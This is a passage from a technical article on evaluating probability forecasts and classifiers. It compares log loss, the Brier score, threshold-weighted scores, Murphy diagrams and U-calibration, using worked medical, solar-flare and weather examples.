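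Their case study uses the tamoxifen thresholds, which range from 1.66% to 3%. They compared four models of breast cancer risk trained on mammography screening data. Two were logistic regressions, one with breast density and one without. The other two used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and they modified one of these to use a 2% decision threshold in training.

| | Other three models | Modified XGBoost |
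|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.155 to 0.156 | 0.193 |
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log loss from thresholds of 1.66% to 3% | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

The modified model was the worst by the ordinary scores but the best over the disputed thresholds, where its log loss was a fifth lower. Moderate changes to the interval did not change the ranking. A hospital that needed a model only for decisions about tamoxifen would be right to choose this one.

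Uncertainty about class frequencies can lead to an interval of thresholds too. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* averages a version of cross-entropy over the range of frequencies that a clinic might meet. For example, South's threshold of 20% became a cut-off of 10% on the uncorrected forecasts when 20% of its patients had cancer instead of 10%. If South expects the frequency to be somewhere between 10% and 20%, it needs good forecasts only between 10% and 20%. The evaluator reweights the men with and without cancer to match each frequency in that range.

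According to the paper, the correction is reasonable when a doctor is diagnosing an existing disease that causes the test results, but less suitable for predicting events such as a future heart attack, where the measured factors help cause the outcome.

Fewer than 15% of the 2,610 machine-learning papers surveyed by Flores and colleagues reported proper scores. AUC was the second most reported metric at ICML and FAccT, after accuracy, and the most reported at CHIL, a health conference. One passage in the survey gives a figure below 5% for log loss, while another gives that figure for all proper scores at ICML. Log loss was rare on either reading, even though developers routinely train models with it.

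### Several candidate distributions

An evaluator may have several plausible distributions of thresholds and no basis for averaging them. Sharma looks for the weight function with the best worst-case guarantee. The guarantee has the form

excess cost under any candidate ≤ C × excess score

The smallest valid multiplier C is the largest ratio of a candidate's density to the weight, across all thresholds and candidates. Multiplying a score by a thousand would divide C by a thousand without changing the score in substance, so Sharma fixes the total weight. Every threshold must also have a weight of at least m, which keeps the score strict.

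The best weight function follows the upper envelope of the candidates, which is the highest of their densities at each threshold. We divide the envelope by a constant and raise the result to m wherever it is lower, choosing the constant so that the weights have the required total. For example, suppose one candidate spreads thresholds evenly between 0 and 50%, with density 2, and the other spreads them evenly between 75% and 100%, with density 4. With a total weight of 2 and m = 1, the best weights are 1.75 on the lower range, 3.5 on the upper range and 1 on the gap between them. C is then 8/7, compared with 2 for the Brier score, whose weight is 2 everywhere.

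Sharma then tested the method on simulated data with three candidates, approximating Beta(2,8), Beta(5,5) and Beta(8,2). Sharma used each score to fit a logistic regression to 1,500 cases, and repeated this 20 times. The regression could represent the true probabilities in only one of the two settings tested. The table shows the excess cost under the worst candidate.

| Score used for fitting | Multiplier C | Excess cost × 1,000, model can fit | Excess cost × 1,000, model cannot fit |
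|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | outside the method | 0.27 | 17.70 |
| Brier score | 1.755 | 0.32 | 16.97 |
| Average of the candidates | 1.601 | 0.32 | 16.96 |
| Envelope | 1.223 | 0.30 | 16.98 |

The envelope reduced the multiplier by 30% relative to the Brier score, but the fitted models did not improve correspondingly. When the regression could represent the truth, log loss had the lowest average, although the differences were no larger than the standard errors of about 0.06. When the regression could not represent the truth, the other three scores beat log loss by about 4% and were nearly tied. This agrees with Buja and colleagues, who found that tailoring helped when the model was too simple. The multiplier limits the harm from a given excess score, but changing the weights also changes the model that training produces.

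The method does not cover log loss, because log loss has infinite total weight. It also cannot handle a candidate that puts all its users at exactly one threshold. A small forecast error can then change the decision for all of them at once, so no finite multiplier works.

### The cost of ignoring other thresholds

A score that gives no weight to thresholds outside an interval is not strict, as Flores and colleagues prove for their bounded scores. If the interval runs from 5% to 20%, a model that gives a man a 25% risk gets the same score as one that gives him a 95% risk, whatever the outcome. The clinics would order a biopsy either way, but the man may want to know which number is right. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* lists strictness among the merits of the ordinary Brier score.

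The range of thresholds can also change after the developer has chosen a model. A better drug lowers the threshold for treatment, and a new use of the same forecast may raise it. If the developer chooses model A for clinics with thresholds between 5% and 20%, and another clinic later adopts it with a threshold of 36%, that clinic's decision cost will be 0.128 per man, compared with 0.080 for B. The modified breast cancer model has the same risk because its decision costs rise steeply at higher thresholds. A hospital that reused its forecasts to decide on a treatment with more serious side effects could do much worse than with the models it rejected.

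Sharma's minimum weight, m, is a partial remedy. It penalizes poor forecasts at every threshold, including those that no candidate covers. The excess cost for a user at any single threshold is then at most √(2R/m), where R is the excess score. This limit rises as m falls. With R = 0.01, it rises from 0.14 at m = 1 to 0.45 at m = 0.1.

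## The case for reporting every threshold instead of an average

A weight function reduces a model's decision costs to a single number, but the model with the better number can still be worse for a particular user. Suppose two models, Alder and Birch, forecast infections among hospital patients, half of whom have a true infection probability of 2% and half 50%.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the low-risk half | 2% | 0.1% |
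| Forecast for the high-risk half | 20% | 50% |
| Excess cross-entropy | 0.112 | 0.021 |
| Excess Brier score | 0.045 | 0.0002 |
| Excess cost per patient at a threshold of 1% | 0 | 0.005 |
| Excess cost per patient at a threshold of 40% | 0.050 | 0 |

Birch is better on cross-entropy and far better on the Brier score, but Alder is better for a ward that regards a missed infection as 99 times as bad as an unnecessary move and so moves patients to a single room whenever their risk exceeds 1%. With Alder the ward moves everyone, at an average cost of 0.0074 per patient, the lowest possible. With Birch it leaves the low-risk patients where they are, and its average cost is 0.0124, two thirds higher.

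Cross-entropy gives thresholds near 0 a large weight, but Birch still scores better. Birch's error affects thresholds from 0.1% to 2%, a range of 3.0 units of log-odds, while Alder's affects thresholds from 20% to 50%, a range of 1.4 units. However, Birch's excess cost never exceeds 0.0095 per patient, and Alder's reaches 0.15.

Changing the weights does not solve the problem. An evaluator who puts nearly all the weight around 1% will prefer Alder, and a ward that gives a harsh drug at a threshold of 40% will then have a decision cost 0.05 higher per patient than with Birch. Whichever model ranks first, one of the two wards does worse with it. Publishing the cost at every threshold instead lets each ward look up its own.

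### Murphy diagrams

A Murphy diagram plots each model's Bayes expected cost B(c) against the threshold c. Ehm, Gneiting, Jordan and Krüger proposed it in 2016 and named it after the meteorologist Allan H. Murphy. Jordan (2016), in *Facets of Forecast Evaluation*, explains that it can be used to check whether a ranking depends on the choice of score, and whether a claim that one forecaster is better is consistent with the user's own preferences. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that Hernández-Orallo and others had proposed the same plot in 2011 as the "Brier curve".

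Drawing the curve requires only the forecasts and outcomes. At each threshold c, we calculate the share of cases that are false alarms, F, and the share that are misses, M, and plot cF + (1 − c)M. These shares change only where c passes one of the forecasts, so the curve consists of straight pieces. For the 100 men with a forecast of 15%, the curve rises to 0.1125 at a threshold of 15%, jumps to 0.2125, and then falls.

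The jump of 0.10 is the gap between the observed frequency of 25% and the forecast of 15%. In general, the curve jumps at each forecast value by that gap times the share of cases with that forecast. A calibrated model's curve therefore has no jumps, and a visible jump shows which forecasts are wrong and in which direction.

### When all proper scores agree

One model dominates another if its curve is never above the other's and is somewhere below it. The dominant model then does at least as well on every proper score, because each score is an integral of the curve with nonnegative weights. This also holds for users with more than two actions, since the cost of any decision about a yes-or-no event is itself a proper score.

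If neither model dominates, the choice of proper score determines which one ranks higher. Each model's curve is lower than the other's somewhere, and because the curves consist of straight pieces, it is lower on a whole interval. A score that puts nearly all its weight on the interval where the first model's curve is lower, and a little everywhere else, is strictly proper and ranks the first model higher. Moving most of the weight to an interval where the second model's curve is lower gives a strictly proper score that ranks the second higher. This applies to Alder and Birch, since neither dominates the other.

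Checking for dominance takes a finite number of steps. The difference between the curves is a straight line between neighbouring forecast values, so comparing them at both ends of each stretch is enough.

Dimitriadis and colleagues describe two situations in which one forecast is guaranteed to dominate another. The recalibrated version of a miscalibrated forecast dominates the original, and the sharper of two calibrated forecasts dominates the other. Sharper means roughly that a forecast's values lie closer to 0 and 1. In their example, the event depends on four independent pieces of information. A forecaster who knows all four dominates one who knows three, who dominates one who knows two, because a forecaster can always ignore extra information.

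They also prove that the Murphy curves of two calibrated forecasts cross exactly as often as their ROC curves. For example, the Murphy curves of the two biopsy models with an AUC of 0.75 cross once, at the 20% threshold where the models have equal costs, and their ROC curves also cross once.

### Solar flares and thunderstorms

In the solar-flare comparison by Dimitriadis and colleagues, one system in a pair dominates the other, while the curves of another pair cross. Flares of at least the smaller of two sizes occurred on 30.3% of the 577 test days.

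| System | Brier score | Log loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | 0.144 | 0.449 | 0.205 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.515 | 0.263 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | infinite | 0.273 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.587 | 0.275 |
| Always stating 30.3% | 0.211 | 0.614 | 0.303 |

The Murphy diagram shows why the Brier score and log loss rank the Korean and Dublin systems in opposite orders. The Dublin system has lower costs at thresholds up to about 30%, and the Korean system has lower costs above 50%, so which is better depends on the user's threshold. NOAA's system has lower costs than the Korean one at every threshold, so it is the better choice of the two for any user.

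Recalibration would also settle the comparison between the Dublin and Korean systems. The Dublin system separates days with flares from days without them better than the Korean system, and its ROC curve lies above the Korean one after PAV recalibration. By the crossing theorem, the recalibrated Dublin forecasts would dominate the recalibrated Korean ones, with Brier scores of 0.159 and 0.177 respectively. The curves cross in the original diagram because Dublin's forecasts are poorly calibrated. A developer can fix that, but a user who must take the forecasts as they are still has to consider the threshold when choosing between the systems.

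The two scores differ more sharply in a second test, on larger flares, which occurred on only 3.5% of the days. One system, NICT, issued only forecasts of 0 and 1. It had by far the best Brier score of 17 systems and the lowest cost at most thresholds, although not at very high ones. Its log loss was infinite, so a ranking by log loss would place it last, even though most users would have had lower costs with it than with any other system in the diagram.

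Loveday and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology also want evaluations to show performance at the thresholds users have. Their example is a city that cancels its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%. Over most of the Australian tropics in summer, the Bureau's meteorologists raise the forecast chance of a thunderstorm to at least 30% whenever the chance of rain exceeds 34%, which makes a thunderstorm icon appear in the public forecast. Apart from some smoothing, this edit changes decisions only for users whose thresholds lie between the automated forecast and 30%. A Murphy diagram would show the effect in that range, while an average would combine it with every other difference between the automated and edited forecasts.

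### Locating the loss from a wrong pooling rule

Tammet and colleagues also draw Murphy diagrams for their pooling rules. In one of their simulations, two models have independent evidence, so multiplying the odds is correct. They measure log loss through betting. A gambler with a combined forecast of q bets a share q of their wealth on the event and the rest against it, at even odds, so their wealth is multiplied by 2q if the event happens and by 2(1 − q) if it does not. The average logarithm of these multipliers equals log 2 minus the log loss.

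A gambler who averages the two probabilities loses 0.0891 bits per round compared with one who knows the true probabilities. Each lost bit halves the first gambler's wealth relative to the second's, so after 100 rounds the first has about 1/480 as much money. The weighted area between the Murphy curves for the averaged and the true probabilities is also 0.0891 bits, or 0.062 in the natural logarithms used for cross-entropy here.

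The average does not show which users lose. In this decision problem, someone sends a possibly faulty answer to a human reviewer when the probability of a fault exceeds c, the cost of a review divided by the harm a fault would do. At c = 0.5, averaging and multiplying lead to the same decisions, so this user loses nothing by averaging. At c = 0.2, the wrong rules raise the cost, for example from a minimum of 0.165 per round to 0.182. Where a question has two possible readings and each probability belongs to one of them, averaging is correct and multiplying loses 0.085 bits. This is almost as much as averaging loses in the first case, and the loss also disappears at c = 0.5.

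Tammet and colleagues add that the Brier score can rank the rules differently. They can measure the distance from the lowest possible curve only because they wrote the simulation and know the true probabilities. With real data, a Murphy diagram shows which of two models has the lower decision cost at a threshold, but not how far either is from the lowest possible cost.

### Protecting every user at once

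Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, also look for forecasts that serve every possible user, whatever their costs. They consider a forecaster who gives a probability every day for T days and a user who acts on it. The user's regret is the total cost of acting on the forecasts minus the total cost of acting every day on the event's overall frequency, which nobody knows until the end. Low regret is much easier to achieve than low excess cost, which is measured against the true probabilities. The U-calibration error is the largest regret of any user whose gains and losses stay within fixed limits. They aim for an error that grows more slowly than T, so that the regret per day shrinks towards zero.

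Their first theorem shows that a good Brier score does not guarantee this. Suppose an event happens on half of all days, and a forecaster who gives only probabilities of 0 and 1 is right 80% of the time. The Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from always stating 50%. A user with North's threshold of 10% misses the event on a tenth of the days and raises a false alarm on another tenth, at an average cost of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.10. A constant forecast of 50% would have led this user to act every day, at an average cost of only 0.05. (Kleinberg and colleagues report the extra 0.05 per day as 0.1 because their scale doubles the costs.) Compared with the constant 50%, the forecasts cost more for every user with a threshold below 20% or above 80%, and less for everyone in between.

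They then prove that no bounded proper score would do better. For any such score, some forecasts do as well as always stating the overall frequency, but do worse than it by a fixed amount per day on another proper score. The theorem does not cover log loss, which is unbounded and would be infinite for the proof's forecasts of 0 and 1. But if the forecaster in the example gives 5% and 95% instead, the cross-entropy is 0.640, better than the 0.693 of always stating 50%. The user with a threshold of 10% makes the same decisions as before and still pays twice as much as necessary.

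Calibration protects every user, because no user's regret exceeds four times the calibration error. Kleinberg and colleagues define this error as the gap between the expected and actual number of events on the days with a given forecast value, added up over all forecast values. But in the worst case, calibration error must grow faster than √T, where T is the number of days. In 2023, the best known lower bound was T^0.528, and the best known algorithm achieved T^(2/3).

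Calibration is also more than users need. Suppose a forecaster states 50% every day for an event that happens on half of the days. If we move each forecast by a different tiny amount towards the actual outcome, no user does worse, but the total calibration error rises from zero to about half the number of days because each forecast value now occurs only once.

For yes-or-no events, a Murphy diagram contains almost everything needed to measure U-calibration. Every bounded proper score is a mixture of single-threshold scores with a limited total weight, so the worst user's regret is at most twice that of the worst single-threshold user. To find the worst single-threshold regret, we draw one Murphy curve for the forecasts and another for always forecasting the event's overall frequency, then find the threshold where the forecasts' curve is furthest above the other. On Kleinberg and colleagues'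 scale, this regret over T forecasts is 2T times the gap at that threshold.

### Forecasting against an adversary

Their algorithm keeps the expected U-calibration error to the order of √T for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses in advance with full knowledge of the method. Each day it draws a random forecast near the average of the outcomes so far. The probability that the forecast is at most v is

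eˣ/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ), where x = (t − 1)(v − m)/√T

for day t and an average so far of m. A user with threshold v then acts with exactly the probability that Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, would recommend for that user's costs. One random forecast does this for all thresholds at once.

The randomness is necessary. Suppose a forecaster states the running average of the outcomes, starting with one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event. The first forecast is 50%. If the event happens, the next forecast is 67%, and if it then doesn't happen, the forecast returns to 50%. If the outcomes keep alternating for 1,000 days, the total cross-entropy is only 3.2 higher than for a constant 50%, or 0.003 per day. But a user with a threshold of 50% fails to act every time the event happens and acts every time it doesn't. This user's decision cost is 0.5 per day, twice the cost of ignoring the forecasts.

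If the outcomes were tosses of a fair coin, this user would lose nothing on average, because both actions would have the same expected cost. The example works only if the outcomes respond to the forecasts or happen to fall in the worst order. It is therefore a stronger warning for someone forecasting competitors' behaviour than for someone forecasting the weather.

In *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond*, Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2024) prove that the running average has regret of order log T for every score that changes smoothly enough with the forecast, including the Brier score, but regret proportional to T for some bounded score. With K classes, they show that the best possible guarantee for all users grows as √(KT), which improves on the K√T of Kleinberg and colleagues. Their method adds a random number of imaginary outcomes of each class to the record before taking the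 average. The guarantee with several classes is slightly weaker because it limits each user's expected regret separately, instead of the expected regret of whichever user turns out worst.

At first, protecting every user meant a worse Brier score. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines the 2023 algorithm when the event never happens. In each of roughly the first √T of T rounds, the algorithm has at least a 12% chance of giving the event a probability of 100%. Over 10,000 days, this adds about 12 to the total Brier score, while the running average makes no error after the first day.

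A different kind of noise removes most of this penalty. For yes-or-no events, the new algorithm forecasts the running average plus random noise whose variance on day t is about 1/t, clipped to stay between 0 and 1. The expected Brier score of a noisy forecast is the score of its mean plus its variance, and these variances add up to only about ln T. The noise is still large enough to keep every threshold user's regret on the order of √T. Frongillo and colleagues extend the result to several classes and to some losses that change steeply near the edges, but all their guarantees require bounded losses and so don't cover cross-entropy.

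### What low regret leaves out

A forecaster who knows the overall frequency and states it every day has a U-calibration error of zero. Low regret therefore means that nobody does much worse by trusting the forecasts than by ignoring them, but it doesn't measure how informative the forecasts are. The condition is also loose. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of an event that happens every day in the first half of the period and never again. Forecasting the running average satisfies U-calibration in the limit, even though the forecast never drops below 50% in the second half.

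A stricter standard uses swap regret, which compares the user's decisions with the best replacement for each action, such as ordering a biopsy every time they decided against one. Kleinberg and colleagues show that forecasts give every user low swap regret if and only if they are calibrated. They consider the stricter standard useful mainly when the events depend on someone who cares how the user acts.

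*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) treats zero U-calibration error as necessary but not sufficient for calibration. It measures miscalibration by the largest swap regret over all users. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) shows that a forecaster can keep every user's swap regret low without minimising the usual calibration error.

But the largest swap regret is hard to measure. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, give an example with perfectly calibrated forecasts spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In a sample of any size, all the forecasts differ, so a hindsight rule can replace each one with the outcome that followed. For a user whose loss is the squared error, the measured regret is then at least 1/9 per case, although the true regret is zero. They prove that no measure can both limit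 the swap regret of all users who take forecasts at face value and converge to zero on samples of calibrated forecasts. Their solution is to have users round the forecasts before acting, so that many cases share one value and a sample can be used to estimate how often the event follows it.

A Murphy diagram avoids this problem because it compares two fixed sets of decisions without searching for the best rule in hindsight.

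### The reply of those who average

Someone has to choose a model for training, a contest or future users, and curves that cross do not determine which one. Dimitriadis and colleagues accept that contests and leader boards need a single number. When they analysed up to 169 forecasts of which families would be evicted, drawing every Murphy curve would have overcrowded the diagram, so they first used average scores, split into calibration and discrimination, to select four forecasts and drew the curves only for those.

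Those who average can also offer a guarantee to every user. If all of a user's possible costs lie in a range of width W, then

average excess cost ≤ W × √(2 × KL)

where KL is the excess cross-entropy. The guarantee holds for any number of classes and actions.

The proof follows a few inequalities. Let P be the true probabilities and Q the forecast, let a(P) and a(Q) be the Bayes decisions, and let L(P, a) be the expected cost of action a when P is true. Let V be half the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q. Changing Q into P moves a total probability of V between outcomes, and the costs of any one action differ by at most W between outcomes. The expected cost of an action therefore changes by at most WV, and we get:

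L(P, a(Q)) ≤ L(Q, a(Q)) + WV ≤ L(Q, a(P)) + WV ≤ L(P, a(P)) + 2WV

The middle step holds because a(Q) is the best action if Q is true. The excess cost is thus at most 2WV, which by Pinsker's inequality, V ≤ √(KL/2), is at most W√(2KL). The bound extends from one case to the average over many because the average of square roots is at most the square root of the average.

Pinsker's inequality follows from the integral over thresholds. With two classes, V is |p − q|, and the KL divergence is the integral of |p − c|/(c(1 − c)) between q and p. The weight 1/(c(1 − c)) is never below 4, and the integral of |p − c| is (p − q)²/2, so the KL divergence is at least 2(p − q)², or 2V². With more classes, we merge the classes whose probability the forecast understates into one group and the rest into another. Merging leaves V unchanged and cannot raise the KL divergence, so the same bound holds.

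Birch's excess cross-entropy is 0.021, which guarantees an excess decision cost of at most 0.20 per patient if costs lie between 0 and 1, and at most 0.10 if there are two actions whose error costs add up to 1. These bounds are too loose to help the ward with a threshold of 1%, which has a cost of 0.0124 and could achieve 0.0074.

The integral gives a sharper limit for such users. If a threshold c lies between the forecast and the true probability p, the KL divergence from p to the forecast is at least the KL divergence from p to c, because the thresholds between c and p are among those that the error crosses. For Birch's low-risk patients, the KL divergence of the forecast is 0.041. If the true probability were above about 5%, its KL divergence from a threshold of 1% would be larger than 0.041, so the ward can lose at most about 0.04 on such a patient (5% minus 1%). The tighter square-root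 bound is 0.14, and the actual loss is 0.01.

A more serious weakness of all these limits is that they depend on the KL divergence, which nobody observes. A model's cross-entropy is its KL divergence plus the cross-entropy of the true probabilities, and an evaluator can measure only the sum, about 0.507 for Alder and 0.416 for Birch. Birch's KL divergence is therefore 0.091 lower than Alder's, but both might be close to zero or far above it. If the evaluator assumes the worst, that the true probabilities have a cross-entropy of zero, the tighter limit for Birch is 0.46 per patient, which is more than the cost of never acting. A lower cross-entropy therefore does not guarantee that a model is better, or even good, at any particular threshold.

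The evaluator can estimate one part of the KL divergence, the calibration loss. We get it by replacing the true probabilities in the proof with the frequency of the event at each forecast value. The guarantee then limits what users lose by acting on the forecasts as given instead of recalibrating them first. Birch's two forecast values separate the two groups of patients exactly, so its calibration loss is the full KL divergence of 0.021, and the evaluator could estimate it with enough data. If a model gives the same forecast to patients with different risks, its calibration loss can be zero even though some ward loses more with it than with a better-informed model.

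## Do extreme thresholds count too much?

Ferrer and Ramos recommend cross-entropy partly because it weights all operating points uniformly. Loveday and colleagues say the same score gives heavy weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. Both descriptions are correct because they use different units for the threshold.

### The same weight in different units

The weight on a threshold depends on how we scale the costs and how we measure thresholds. The table gives the weights for thresholds measured in probability and in log-odds, on both cost scales used so far (two error costs that add up to 1, and costs of 1/a_i).

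| Costs of a false alarm and a miss | Thresholds measured in | Weight in log loss | Weight in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and 1 − c | probability | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 2 |
| c and 1 − c | log-odds | 1 | 2c(1 − c) |
| 1/(1 − c) and 1/c | probability | 1 | 2c(1 − c) |
| 1/(1 − c) and 1/c | log-odds | c(1 − c) | 2c²(1 − c)² |

Log loss appears to favour extreme thresholds in the first row, treat all thresholds alike in the next two, and favour moderate thresholds in the last. Brümmer and Doddington use the units of the last row in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, where the weights of log loss form a bell-shaped curve that peaks at a threshold of one half.

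All four rows describe the same two scores. False alarms from every user with a threshold between 1% and 2% add 0.0102 to the log loss and 0.0003 to the Brier score, whichever of these units we use.

The comparison between the two scores doesn't depend on the units either. In every row, the log loss weight divided by the Brier score weight is 1/(2c(1 − c)), which is 50.5 at a threshold of 1% and 2 at 50%. So log loss counts a 1% threshold, relative to a 50% threshold, about 25 times as heavily as the Brier score does.

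### Frequency times stakes

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, describe a user by a threshold c and by b, the sum of the two error costs, which measures how much is at stake. They fix b at 2 for everyone and average over a distribution of thresholds.

If b differs between users, the weight on a threshold is the share of users who have it, multiplied by the average amount they have at stake. A score determines only this product, so a weight of 100 could mean many users with little at stake or a few users with a great deal.

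To choose between the scores, we therefore need to know how the stakes change with the threshold. Suppose equally many users have thresholds near 1% and near 40%. Either the action costs everyone 1,000 and the cost of a miss varies between users, or a miss costs everyone 1,000 and the cost of the action varies.

| | Threshold of 1% | Threshold of 40% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total stake if every false alarm costs 1,000 | 100,000 | 2,500 | 40 |
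| Total stake if every miss costs 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,667 | 0.6 |
| Weight in log loss | 101 | 4.2 | 24 |
| Weight in Brier score | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Log loss fits the first case better, and the Brier score fits the second. The burden of a biopsy is much the same for every patient, while the harm from a missed cancer depends on the patient's age and the type of cancer, so biopsy decisions resemble the first case. An example of the second case would be several drugs that prevent the same illness but have different side effects.

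We can't read the first row of the earlier table as a population of users with equal stakes, because the shares of a population must add up to 1, but the total of 1/(c(1 − c)) over all thresholds is infinite. If we keep only thresholds from 1% to 99%, the total is finite, and thresholds from 10% to 90% hold 48% of it. This share falls to 32% if we keep thresholds from 0.1% to 99.9%, and it approaches zero as the range widens further. Log loss can still represent a real population if the stakes vary. For example, thresholds could be uniform between 0 and 1, with stakes equal to 1/(c(1 − c)). But then a few users have very large stakes, and the average stake is infinite.

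### When the extremes affect a comparison

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.999 to an event that does not happen. The log loss is 6.91, and thresholds above 0.9 contribute 4.61 of it, or two thirds. The Brier score is 0.998, and the same thresholds contribute 0.188 of it, or 19%. If the forecaster had said 0.99, the log loss would have been 2.30 lower and the Brier score only 0.018 lower.

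If all forecasts lie between 1% and 99%, users with thresholds outside that range act the same way whatever the forecast. Their decision costs add the same 0.010 to the log loss of every case for every model, so they cannot change a ranking. The infinite weight near 0 and 1 therefore affects rankings only when some model makes forecasts there.

### Should a stated zero be ruinous?

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, derives the Brier score from axioms and criticizes the logarithmic score as too sensitive to small probabilities. One axiom requires the excess score to stay the same if the forecast and the true probability are swapped. If an event has a true probability of 0.1% and the forecast is 0, the excess Brier score is 0.000001, and swapping the two doesn't change it. The excess log loss is infinite before the swap and 0.001 after it.

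The objection that extreme thresholds count too much is strongest for a forecast of exactly 0. If the true risk is 0.1%, a forecast of one in a million has an excess log loss of 0.0059, and a forecast of one in a trillion has 0.0197. The expected penalty rises slowly as the forecast approaches 0 because the event is rare, although when the event does happen, the log loss is 13.8 for the first forecast and 27.6 for the second.

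Ferrer defends the infinite penalty with the example of a program that looks for malignant tumours in medical images. Ferrer argues that doctors should probably not use the program if it ever gives a tumour probability of 0 to a patient who has one. Among 10,000 patients, one such error would add only 0.0001 to the Brier score. Betting provides another defence. A gambler who stakes their wealth in proportion to their probabilities, as in the example of Tammet and colleagues, loses everything if an event they gave a probability of 0 happens.

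Ferrer's example supports a heavy penalty, but not every detail of log loss. A doctor with a threshold of 5% sends the patient home whether the forecast is 1% or 0. The forecast of 0 does more harm only if someone would have acted on a risk below 1%, for example by ordering a cheap follow-up scan. Log loss also differs by 6.9 between forecasts of one in a million and one in a billion if the event happens. That difference comes entirely from users who consider a miss at least a million times as bad as a false alarm.

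Such users may exist in earthquake forecasting, where a false alarm about a building's safety can do little harm compared with its collapse. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares the Brier score and log loss for an event with a true probability of 0.1%. The Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, so on average a forecast of 0 scores better than any forecast above 0.2%. Log loss penalizes underestimates more. Under log loss, a forecast of 0.01% is about five times as bad as one of 0.19%, although both are off by 0.09 percentage points. The paper adds that the Brier score may suit uses where overconfidence is less dangerous.

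A score can put too much weight on extreme thresholds. When costs are scaled so that log loss weights all probability thresholds equally, thresholds below 0.1% or above 99.9% get 0.2% of the weight in log loss, 4% in the boosting loss and 0.0006% in the Brier score. Brümmer and Doddington attribute the boosting loss's poor results in speaker recognition to its heavy weighting of extreme thresholds, which lets a few outliers dominate.

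### Zeros and clipping

A forecaster may state a probability of zero without being certain. Some forecasters simulate the future many times and report how often each outcome occurred. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) warns that when counts are forecast this way, the log loss is infinite if the observed count never appeared in the simulations. With 1,000 simulations, an outcome with a true probability of 0.1% fails to appear 37% of the time. If that outcome then occurs, the score is infinite because there were too few simulations, even if the model is good.

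One infinite value makes the whole average infinite, however good the other forecasts are. Evaluators can avoid this by clipping the forecasts, for example by raising every probability below 0.001 to 0.001.

Clipping predictions to between 0.001 and 0.999 makes log loss rank models the same way as a bounded score from Flores and colleagues. Users with thresholds outside that range no longer count, and the score is no longer strictly proper.

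The floor can also decide which of two models ranks higher. Suppose a model called Cedar is tested on 1,000 cases and gives a probability of 0 to one event that happens. Its other cases contribute 0.200 to its cross-entropy. Another model, Elm, has a cross-entropy of 0.220 and makes no such error. With a floor of 0.001, the error adds 0.007 to Cedar's cross-entropy, and Cedar ranks higher. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, it adds 0.035, and Elm ranks higher. The floor determines the most extreme users who count, even when an evaluator picks it only to avoid a software error.

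### How many cases the extremes require

Even without zeros, evidence about extreme thresholds accumulates slowly. Among 10,000 patients with a true risk of 0.1%, ten have the disease on average, give or take about three. If a forecaster correctly states 0.1% for each patient, estimating the cross-entropy with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 76,000 patients. Estimating the Brier score with the same relative precision takes about 100,000. Log loss varies more in absolute terms, but its average is also larger, so switching to the Brier score does not make forecasts of rare events easier to evaluate.

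Log loss can also be the better guide to which of two forecasts is right. In the earlier hospital example, Alder forecast an infection risk of 2% for low-risk patients and Birch forecast 0.1%. Suppose an evaluator has data on 100 of these patients.

| Infections among 100 patients | Chance if the true risk is 2% | Chance if the true risk is 0.1% | Better log loss | Better Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
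| 0 | 13.3% | 90.5% | Birch | Birch |
| 1 | 27.1% | 9.1% | Alder | Birch |
| 2 or more | 59.7% | 0.5% | Alder | Alder |

If the true risk is 2%, log loss picks the wrong forecast 13% of the time and the Brier score 40% of the time. If the true risk is 0.1%, log loss picks the wrong forecast 9.5% of the time and the Brier score 0.5% of the time. The two error rates add up to 23% for log loss and 41% for the Brier score. No method of choosing from these data has a lower sum than log loss. The difference between two forecasts' total log losses is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, so log loss picks the forecast with the higher likelihood, which minimises the sum by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

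This advantage is guaranteed only if one of the two forecasts is right. It also comes from a single infection, which is enough to change the ranking by log loss. A mistake in recording that patient's outcome would change the ranking too.

### Scoring with one threshold per case

An evaluator can also use the integral over thresholds to estimate a score without seeing the probabilities. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) studies this setting, where the evaluator can pick one threshold for each case and learn only whether the classifier's hidden probability reaches it.

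Some language models let an evaluator observe decisions at a chosen threshold. The evaluator asks a question with two possible answers and adds a constant to the model's internal score for one of them. If the constant is minus the log-odds of the threshold, the model gives that answer exactly when that answer's original probability is at least the threshold. In 4,000 test queries on four models, the answers agreed with the hidden probabilities every time.

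The evaluator draws a threshold at random and multiplies the loss at that threshold by the weight. If the draw is uniform, the result equals the log loss or Brier score on average, because the average over thresholds is the integral of the weighted loss. The random draw adds variance to the variation between cases. For an event that happens, Plaud and colleagues derive an added variance of 1/p − 1 − (ln p)² for log loss, where p is the forecast, and at most 1/3 for the Brier score. The table applies their formulas to three forecasts.

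| Forecast for an event that happens | Log loss | Added variance, log loss | Added variance, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 3.70 | 0.32 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 951 | 0.33 |

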